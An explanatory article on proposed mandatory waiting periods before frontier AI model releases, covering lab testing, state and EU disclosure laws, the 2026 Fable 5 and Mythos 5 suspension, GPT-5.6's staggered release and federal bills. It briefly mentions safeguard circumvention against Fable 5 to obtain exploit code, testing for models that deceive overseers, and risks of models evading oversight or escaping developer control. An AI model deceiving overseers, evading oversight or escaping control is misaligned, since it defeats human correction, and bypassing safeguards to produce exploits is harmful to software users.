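# Mandatory waiting periods before the release of frontier AI models

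## How frontier AI models are released and checked today

A mandatory waiting period is a proposed rule that would bar every developer from releasing a new frontier AI model until a fixed number of days had passed, whatever its safety tests showed. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train them, usually called labs, currently choose their own launch dates. Government bodies test some models before launch, and California and the European Union require developers to meet certain obligations around the time of a launch, but none of these measures imposes a fixed wait.

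### From training to public release

A lab trains a model in two main phases. In the first, the model, a network of adjustable numbers called weights, processes an enormous body of text. It predicts the next fragment of each passage, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make similar errors less likely. Thousands of chips repeat this process for weeks or months. Lawmakers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and the US state laws on frontier models set their threshold at 10²⁶.

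The resulting model can continue a text, but it is an erratic assistant and does not reliably refuse dangerous requests. A second phase of training therefore shapes its behaviour. Staff supply sample answers, people or other AI systems rate the model's attempts, and the training rewards the better ones, along with correct solutions to coding or mathematics problems. Labs save versions of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Training may continue after testers begin, so the checkpoint they examine can differ from the one customers get.

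Labs commonly use a model internally before anyone outside has access, for instance to write software or help with research on the next model. Legislators have begun to treat this internal use as a risk in itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires labs with annual revenue above $500 million to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. These labs must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments, by default every three months. The law doesn't limit how long or how widely a lab may use an unreleased model internally.

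Testing overlaps with training and internal use. Some tests measure the model's capabilities, such as whether it can give expert-level help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network unaided. Others measure how well its safeguards work, including the refusals it learned in training and the separate filters that scan requests and answers.

A lab may then give selected partners access to the model before everyone else. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in this way in April 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. Giving software maintainers early access to such a model lets them repair flaws before attackers can use it to find them.

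Public release comes last, when the lab makes the model available to customers or to anyone who wants it. A model may legally count as deployed before then. The California Legislature defined deployment as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and excluded access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, giving an unreleased model to partners for their own work probably counts as deployment, but sending it to an outside tester does not.

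### Hosted services and published weights

Labs release models in two ways, and the choice affects how much depends on the checks before launch. With a hosted service, the weights stay on computers that the lab or its cloud provider controls. Users send requests through a website or their own software and receive only the answers. The lab can therefore watch for misuse, close an account, tighten a filter, put an older version back or switch the model off. Governments can also use this control to restrict access. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who are not US citizens. An order like that can work only while users have to go through the company's servers.

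This control lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. Anyone who stole a copy would have the whole model, which is one reason California requires large labs to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what users have already done with it.

In an open-weight release, the lab publishes the model's weights. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and train it further, including to remove its refusals. The lab can delete its own files, but other people's copies remain, and it cannot see or filter the requests sent to them. If someone finds a dangerous capability after launch, the provider of a hosted model can usually limit further damage, but the publisher of an open-weight model can do very little. Its last chance to act on a test result is therefore before launch.

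California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives if they passed certain risk thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### Who tests before launch

The lab that develops a model does much of the testing itself. It knows the model best and has the most direct access to it, but it also has the strongest interest in launching. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code of practice, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to the think tank CSIS. The 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for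 dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism, CSIS also notes. The finding covers only what firms report, so a lab that tested thoroughly but published nothing would look no better than one that skipped the tests.

Labs also bring in outside evaluators and pay some of them. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people overseeing it. Unless a law or code requires otherwise, the lab decides whom to invite, what access to give them and how long they have.

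Testing is difficult even for people with time and access. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge existing methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, especially for frontier systems, because what these systems can do depends on the prompt, the connected tools and the surrounding software. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

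In the United States, the government checks frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its core work changed little, and it still evaluates frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

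CAISI works through agreements with individual labs. The first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the current administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware describes these five as every major US frontier lab, though the list omits Meta.

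CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were of unreleased models, but the agreements also cover assessment after launch, so the total does not show how many tests came early enough to affect a release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. This is a reasonable guide to what an attacker might get out of the model if the safeguards failed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part.

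All of this is voluntary. NIST mentions no minimum time for testing and no power to delay a launch, and it lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support. In May 2026 CAISI also lacked permanent legal standing. Tom's Hardware reported that lawmakers had introduced draft legislation to provide it but had not passed any. The White House considered going further that spring, but its June 2026 executive order created only another voluntary scheme.

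Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a government body also founded in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. It tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons, how well they can hack, and whether they can act outside human control. It also tries to break labs' safeguards. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Like the American institute, the British one gets access to unreleased models by agreement with the labs.

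### What the law requires before launch

No federal statute governs the launch of a frontier model, so the binding US requirements come from the states. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the launch of each new frontier model or major revision of an earlier one. The report covers basics such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Labs with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A lab can publish the report and release the model at the same time.

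California's law sets several deadlines, but they all start after an event, and none delays a launch. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its safety framework, the document that sets out how a large lab manages catastrophic risk.

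The framework could indirectly create a binding delay. A large lab that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so if a lab wrote a minimum testing period into the document, California could in principle penalise it for launching early. However, the lab could remove that commitment whenever it wanted, provided that it published the revised framework with a justification.

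New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its timing rule matches California's: the report is due before or at the time of deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contact people, and the company renews it every two years or when the details change.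 It does not describe the risks of any particular model, and the text sets no interval between filing and launch.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a law that will take effect on the same day as New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law uses California's "before, or concurrently with" wording for the transparency report. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The 90-day period delays the audit requirement and does not stop the company from launching models. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law but does not approve or reject individual models.

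The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. Its strictest requirements start at 10²⁵ training operations, and the European AI Office can also apply them to smaller models. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the European and American thresholds. Developers of the covered models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it agree to outside evaluation of their models, unless a new model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

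The periods that CSIS lists from the code, from two to fifteen days, all apply to incident reporting. The Act also gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission about a model, counted from when the model meets the computing threshold or the developer learns that it will, but it doesn't require them to wait after filing. Signatories to the code also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally due by the time the model goes on the market. As in the three states, a developer can therefore file and launch on the same day.

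## What counts as a mandatory waiting period

By late 2026 people were using "waiting period" for more than one kind of rule. Each can be described by the act it bars, the models it covers, the event that starts the clock, the number of days it runs, and whether it ends by date alone or also requires a finding about the model. A pure waiting period is compulsory, treats every lab the same and ends by date alone. Once it ends, the lab may launch even if its tests went badly or it ran none, unless some other law stops it. The best-known legal use of the term is in US merger law, which requires the parties to a large merger to notify the antitrust authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal.

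### The five settings

Waiting periods would usually bar public release, but labs launch models in stages, so a drafter has to decide which stage counts. A rule that bars only the launch to the general public would let a lab sell access to a hundred large companies on the first day. A rule that bars access for any third party, which is roughly how California defines deployment, would prevent this, but it would also delay software maintainers who need early access to a powerful model to repair flaws in their software. A drafter could exempt maintainers, but would then have to define who qualifies.

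A mandatory waiting period can also apply to something other than release. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law that would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. He described the wait as a "control rod" on the speed of automated AI development, as Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. The law would set the length of the wait, but it would not in itself delay a launch, because the lab could sell the model during the wait.

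Legislators have mostly used training computation to decide which models a rule covers. A Senate bill on compulsory testing from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A lab can estimate its computation before training starts, so it knows early whether it will have to wait. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would have the law cover large developers instead. They argue that what a system can do depends increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power spent on running it, and that a threshold based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date.

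A waiting period needs a test for what counts as a new model, because labs release revisions all the time. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The pair would need one waiting period if the rule counts underlying models, but two if it counts each combination of model and safeguards. The second rule would also make a lab wait before strengthening a filter after launch.

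The waiting period could start when training ends, when the lab announces the model, or when the lab registers the finished model with an authority or auditor. Outsiders cannot see when training ends, but registration leaves a dated record. However, the lab chooses when to register, so it could register an early checkpoint, keep training during the waiting period, and release a different model at the end, unless the rule ties registration to one exact version.

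In 2026, labs and officials suggested several kinds of delay, ranging from 14 to 90 days. A longer wait gives testers more time but places a greater burden on the lab and its customers. Ninety days may be far too long for a modest upgrade and too short for a model with a dangerous new skill. A pure waiting period is still the same length for every model, because varying it with the danger would require someone to judge each one.

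Ending the wait on a fixed date avoids the same kind of judgement. If the wait ends only when a reviewer is satisfied, two labs that file on the same day may launch months apart. That would undermine the main argument for waiting periods, which is that an equal delay removes the reward for skipping tests. The drawback of a fixed date is that the wait ends on schedule even if the model is dangerous.

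### Notice, review, licensing and pauses

An advance-notice rule requires a lab to tell the authorities about a model before launch. Whatever it is called, the rule is a waiting period if launching before the notice period ends is unlawful. If a lab that gives late notice can still launch on the day it planned and only has to pay a fine, the rule is about notice. In May 2026, accounts of a leaked draft executive order suggested that labs might have to hand over new frontier models 90 days before release. Some companies wanted 14 days instead, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The order that Trump signed on 2 June provided only for voluntary testing.

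Pre-release review means that outsiders examine a model before launch, with or without the power to stop it. In mid-2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a review body funded by the labs and backed by the US government. Labs would at first share models with it voluntarily "up to 30 days before release", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Thirty days is the maximum, so a lab could share its model a week before launch and still follow the plan, whereas a waiting period sets a minimum. Once the tests proved reliable, Hassabis wanted labs to have to pass them before deploying a model in the United States, which would turn the scheme into licensing.

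Under licensing, a lab may not launch a model until an authority approves it. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes a compulsory review of this type that would keep models that fail off the market. Licensing can be faster than a fixed wait for a model that passes quickly, and much slower for one that raises doubts. Sexton concedes that government agencies can take years to act, while labs ship new models every few months. A lapse clause limits the delay by letting the lab launch if the reviewer misses its deadline. It also makes the scheme more like a waiting period, since an overloaded reviewer would often miss the deadline, which would then determine when the lab could launch.

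A general pause stops or delays the development of more powerful models at all labs. Anthropic has floated a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely based on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. A waiting period delays a model's release but doesn't restrict training. A lab that finishes a model every four months and waits 60 days before each release still launches one every four months, each two months later than it otherwise would, unless it needs revenue or user data from one model to build the next. Amodei favours speed limits but calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

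A lab can also hold back a model voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed wait for its own research and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Neither step binds its rivals, and Anthropic can drop either one. An opinionated post on a software blog, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, also criticizes Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model, because nobody outside the company saw the original date and the company alone decides when it is ready to proceed. The criticism has some merit, although Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

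### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government held back frontier models from two companies within two weeks, but neither delay was a waiting period.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, a government export-control directive barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive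 an escalation in the use of export controls.

The concern turned out to come from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the check. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

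On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to an official evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands). He also said that exporters no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including that it would look for security risks proactively.

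The directive resembled a waiting period only in being compulsory. It barred foreign access to two named models that one company, Anthropic, had already launched. The bar lasted 18 days because officials took that long to be satisfied, and on 12 June Anthropic's customers did not know when it would end. Because the directive required a licence and ended through an evaluation, it looks much more like licensing, applied after launch instead of before.

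### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). About 20 partners were to get the model first, according to Quartz (2026).

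Altman hoped to release the model widely a "couple of weeks later", but the request had no end date. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, two weeks after the request became public.

The government and OpenAI described the arrangement differently. OpenAI said that customers had to be cleared by the government first, and a person familiar with the talks spoke of a "green light" for the wide launch. A White House official rejected that account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026), adding that testing was voluntary and that the labs alone decide when and how widely to launch. The official also cited the order of 2 June, which rules out compulsory federal licensing or preclearance. (Whether an enforced wait would count as preclearance is unclear,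 since nobody clears anything.)

By the official's account, OpenAI chose to delay its own model, and legally the delay probably was voluntary. In practice, OpenAI received the request while a government directive was keeping the models of its main rival, Anthropic, offline, and Altman made plain that this was not how he wanted to release models. But the source who described the request to Axios said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic directive, so fear of similar treatment cannot be the whole explanation.

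| | Pure waiting period | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Disputed; officials call it voluntary |
| Barred act | Public release | Access by foreign nationals, after launch | Release beyond approved partners |
| Covered models | All that meet a legal test | Two, from one lab | One family, from one lab |
| Start of the clock | Filing date | No clock; immediate effect | No clock; request before launch |
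| Length | Fixed in advance | Open; 18 days in the event | Open; about two weeks in the event |
| What ended it | The date | An official evaluation | Further tests and meetings |

The GPT-5.6 delay comes closer to the definition, because it applied before public release and left the lab free to train and test. If Congress had required every lab to run such a preview for 14 days, that would have been a waiting period with an exemption for approved partners.

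### The case against case-by-case delay

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the two June episodes a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Critics usually object that nobody could know the rules in advance. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Another investor, Paul Kedrosky, expected markets to value labs less if the government could delay their best products. A fixed wait would also cost a lab money, but investors could estimate how much.

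Sexton worries about favouritism. The order against Anthropic came after Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon and another company warned officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton asks whether a similar warning about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable 5, would have led to a similar order. The GPT-5.6 request weakens this suspicion a little, since within two weeks the administration was restraining OpenAI too, reportedly because the new model had "Mythos-like" abilities. But OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the difference came from the risk, the timing or each company's relationship with the administration.

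Not everyone who disliked the June episodes would prefer a fixed wait. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected to any restriction on access to advanced American models, arguing that the country is in a race. His objection also applies to a delay that treats every lab alike. Anthropic, ARI and Sexton want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but under a statute with clear standards. A waiting period is predictable because officials don't have to judge whether a model is dangerous, whereas these three want officials to make that judgement by published rules.

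A waiting period alone would not have protected Anthropic in June either. It received the directive three days after launch because of a weakness that another company had reported. Unless Congress also limited the export-control powers behind the directive, the government could issue a similar one for a model that had completed its waiting period.

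## The proposals made in 2026

The June episodes were one-off decisions about particular models. In the same year, the White House, three labs and several members of Congress proposed standing rules for every sufficiently powerful model. Most of these proposals set a number of days before launch. Some use it to limit how long a reviewer may take. Only the others, which set a minimum time a lab must wait, impose a waiting period.

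Two Senate bills from Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, come closest to a mandatory waiting period. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed them or any competing bill. The only federal measure in effect, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, is voluntary for labs.

### Voluntary access for up to 30 days

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for AI labs. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a lab can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted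 partners" who will get it early.

The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The threshold is also secret, so while a lab can ask where its own model stands, its rivals and customers cannot confirm that comparable models went through the same process.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the general public usually gets a model later. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), therefore expects that the delay to the open market could exceed 30 days. A lab that used the full month and then ran a preview as long as GPT-5.6's would reach the public after about six weeks. But a lab could also hand over its model for two days, or not at all. Fenwick finds no penalty in the order for opting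 out and no authority to delay a release, but adds that refusal may be costly because the federal government is a big customer for many of these systems.

The administration had considered a stronger order. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and the draft that Trump postponed in May had a 90-day window. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the postponed draft nearly identical to the final one, so the length of the window may have been the main change between May and June. A compulsory 90-day review would have been much closer to a waiting period, but it isn't clear that any draft included both features.

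The final order's clause against compulsory licensing and preclearance limits what agencies can do under the order, but it does not stop Congress from passing a compulsory scheme.

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. Three days later, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration. According to the announcement from Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), basic questions remained about how the framework would work. The senators also called the administration's handling of the Anthropic and OpenAI models haphazard.

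The choice of trusted partners has also drawn criticism. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, said that involving the government could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. Fenwick worries that a business building products on frontier models will fall behind if a competitor gets early access as a trusted partner, though a delay changes little if all such businesses wait together. A compulsory waiting period that exempted partners would have the same problem.

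*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis published on 14 July, has the same 30-day ceiling in its voluntary first stage. Hassabis models the reviewing body on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. He gives no minimum length for the voluntary stage or for the later one, in which a model would have to pass the tests before launch in the United States.

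His coverage rule is broader than the order's. The standards body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks and update them as models improved. Any model above the thresholds would be covered, regardless of its country of origin or whether the developer published its weights. Models below them, including most of those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Because coverage would depend on performance, a lab might not know whether a model was covered until it had finished training it.

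Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the dangers became serious enough, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a slowdown would be closer to a general pause than to a waiting period.

### Compulsory review with a deadline

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. The plan would have Congress require an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before the public release of the most capable models. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a launch. The lab would decide whether to launch, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

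Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation, but OpenAI does not suggest how long it should be. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the lab could launch without penalty. A lab that expects bad results would therefore have a reason to want CAISI to miss the deadline, because CAISI might have little to publish from an unfinished evaluation.

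In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would bind labs only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with new releases. OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan's larger concern is that Congress could do this immediately, while the tests, definitions and outside assessors that the federal scheme depends on could take years to build. In the meantime, labs would no longer have to follow California's rules, and the federal replacement would not yet work.

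OpenAI also asks for clear thresholds for when a revised model needs a new evaluation, so that labs can keep updating their products. Khan's objection to the entry threshold also applies here. Until someone writes the thresholds down, nobody can tell whether the rule would cover only a handful of models or would also burden startups trying to reach the frontier.

The American AI Security Act also combines compulsory review with a lapse clause, but its reviewer has more power. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a lab would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The lab would have to do this before the model's first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would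 look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30. If it didn't finish in time, the lab could launch anyway. Otherwise, the lab could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so a lab that needed four months to repair a weakness would wait four months. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations, which would presumably settle whether a lab could launch early if the NSA finished in a week.

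At an event in Washington on 17 November, Gottheimer said it was "very important" to look at powerful models before labs deploy them. He said outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This argument supports having the NSA do the review but gives no reason for wanting a delay in itself, and the bill treats the 30 days as a limit on the reviewer's time.

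### Warner's two Senate bills

U.S. Senator Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, introduced on 21 July, would require a company to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before it introduces the model "into interstate or foreign commerce." The company would have to hand over whatever the NSA needs to run the model, including its weights. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes this requirement as part of the first federal mandate for access before release.

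During the 21 days, the NSA could test the model and give the company nonbinding guidance about security threats. The section on testing gives no one the power to block the launch or lengthen the wait, whatever the NSA finds. The bill's stated purpose is to enable testing, but in effect it would create a short waiting period.

The bill defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety. It sets no threshold of computing power. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from government, industry and independent research, would develop the tests that determine which abilities qualify. The words "could be modified" would cover a model that becomes dangerous only after further training, a realistic worry when the weights are public, but they also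 make it hard to tell which models fall outside the definition. A lab could contest whether it must enter its model in the bill's public registry, but the bill does not specify whether winning that dispute would also lift the 21-day duty.

The phrase "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" does not make clear which stage of a launch the lab must delay. Selling a preview to a few large customers would probably count, although the section's heading refers to "public release". The bill would partly solve the problem of software maintainers who need early access by letting operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that maintain systems for them, examine unreleased models on a secure NSA test-bed. They could look for weaknesses in their own systems during the wait without an exemption.

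A more serious gap is that the section has no rule for revised models and does not require a lab to launch the same version that the NSA received, so the lab could keep training the model during the wait.

The fines start at $100,000 a day and apply only to breaches of the 21-day rule. They accrue for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance, so a lab that launched early could still be fined for days after the 21-day period ended. But the Attorney General must first give the lab notice and seven days to fix the breach by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A lab that did so in time would apparently owe nothing. Withdrawing the model would not work if the lab had published its weights.

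The bill, S. 5061, went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)*. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the committee. PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a legislative tracker's summary, lists no cosponsors or votes.

Warner introduced his next bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, this time with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported. Lab executives were warning about rogue AI agents at the time, and voters were increasingly anxious about the technology. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and set the period of access before release at 45 days, more than twice as long as in the July bill.

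On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that, according to Warner's office, Cruz objected. The failure therefore shows little about how a vote would have gone. On the same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Two days later Warner said he would keep pushing his own bill.

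### Powers to stop a dangerous model

Anthropic's proposals do not include a fixed waiting period. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which Khan likens to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. Under the framework, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

By October, Anthropic representatives were quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill. Politico revealed it on 16 October, and CNA carried Reuters' summary. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each lab and its frontier models. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it to the department,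 which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model.

The judge could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in Anthropic's framework. As Politico described the bill, though, a model could do badly in an evaluation and still fall well short of the standard for a judge to stop it. The evaluations are also periodic, so one could come after a launch, when it would be too late to recall published weights.

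The draft would also forbid every other federal department, agency and officer to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause after what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but any lab that fears another sudden directive could support it for the same reason. A wait of known length and a court with a high threshold for acting would both give labs some predictability. The court would affect a lab only if its model was very dangerous, whereas the wait would delay every launch.

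Other proposals would give the government more discretion. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, goes furthest and combines a general pause with licensing. It would freeze development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its rules, and labs would then need federal approval for each public release, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

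### The proposals on the five settings

| Proposal | Barred act | Covered models | Start of the clock | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | None; voluntary access before release to partners | Above a classified hacking threshold | Government gets access | Up to 30 days | The lab's choice |
| OpenAI blueprint, 2 June | Public release | The most capable models | Not specified | A deadline, no figure given | Finished evaluation or missed deadline |
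| Hassabis plan, first stage | None; voluntary review | Above benchmark thresholds | Lab shares the model | Up to 30 days | The lab's choice |
| Hassabis plan, later stage | Deployment in the US | Above benchmark thresholds | Not specified | None fixed | Passing the tests |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, July | Introduction into commerce | High performance at dangerous tasks | NSA gets access | At least 21 days | The date |
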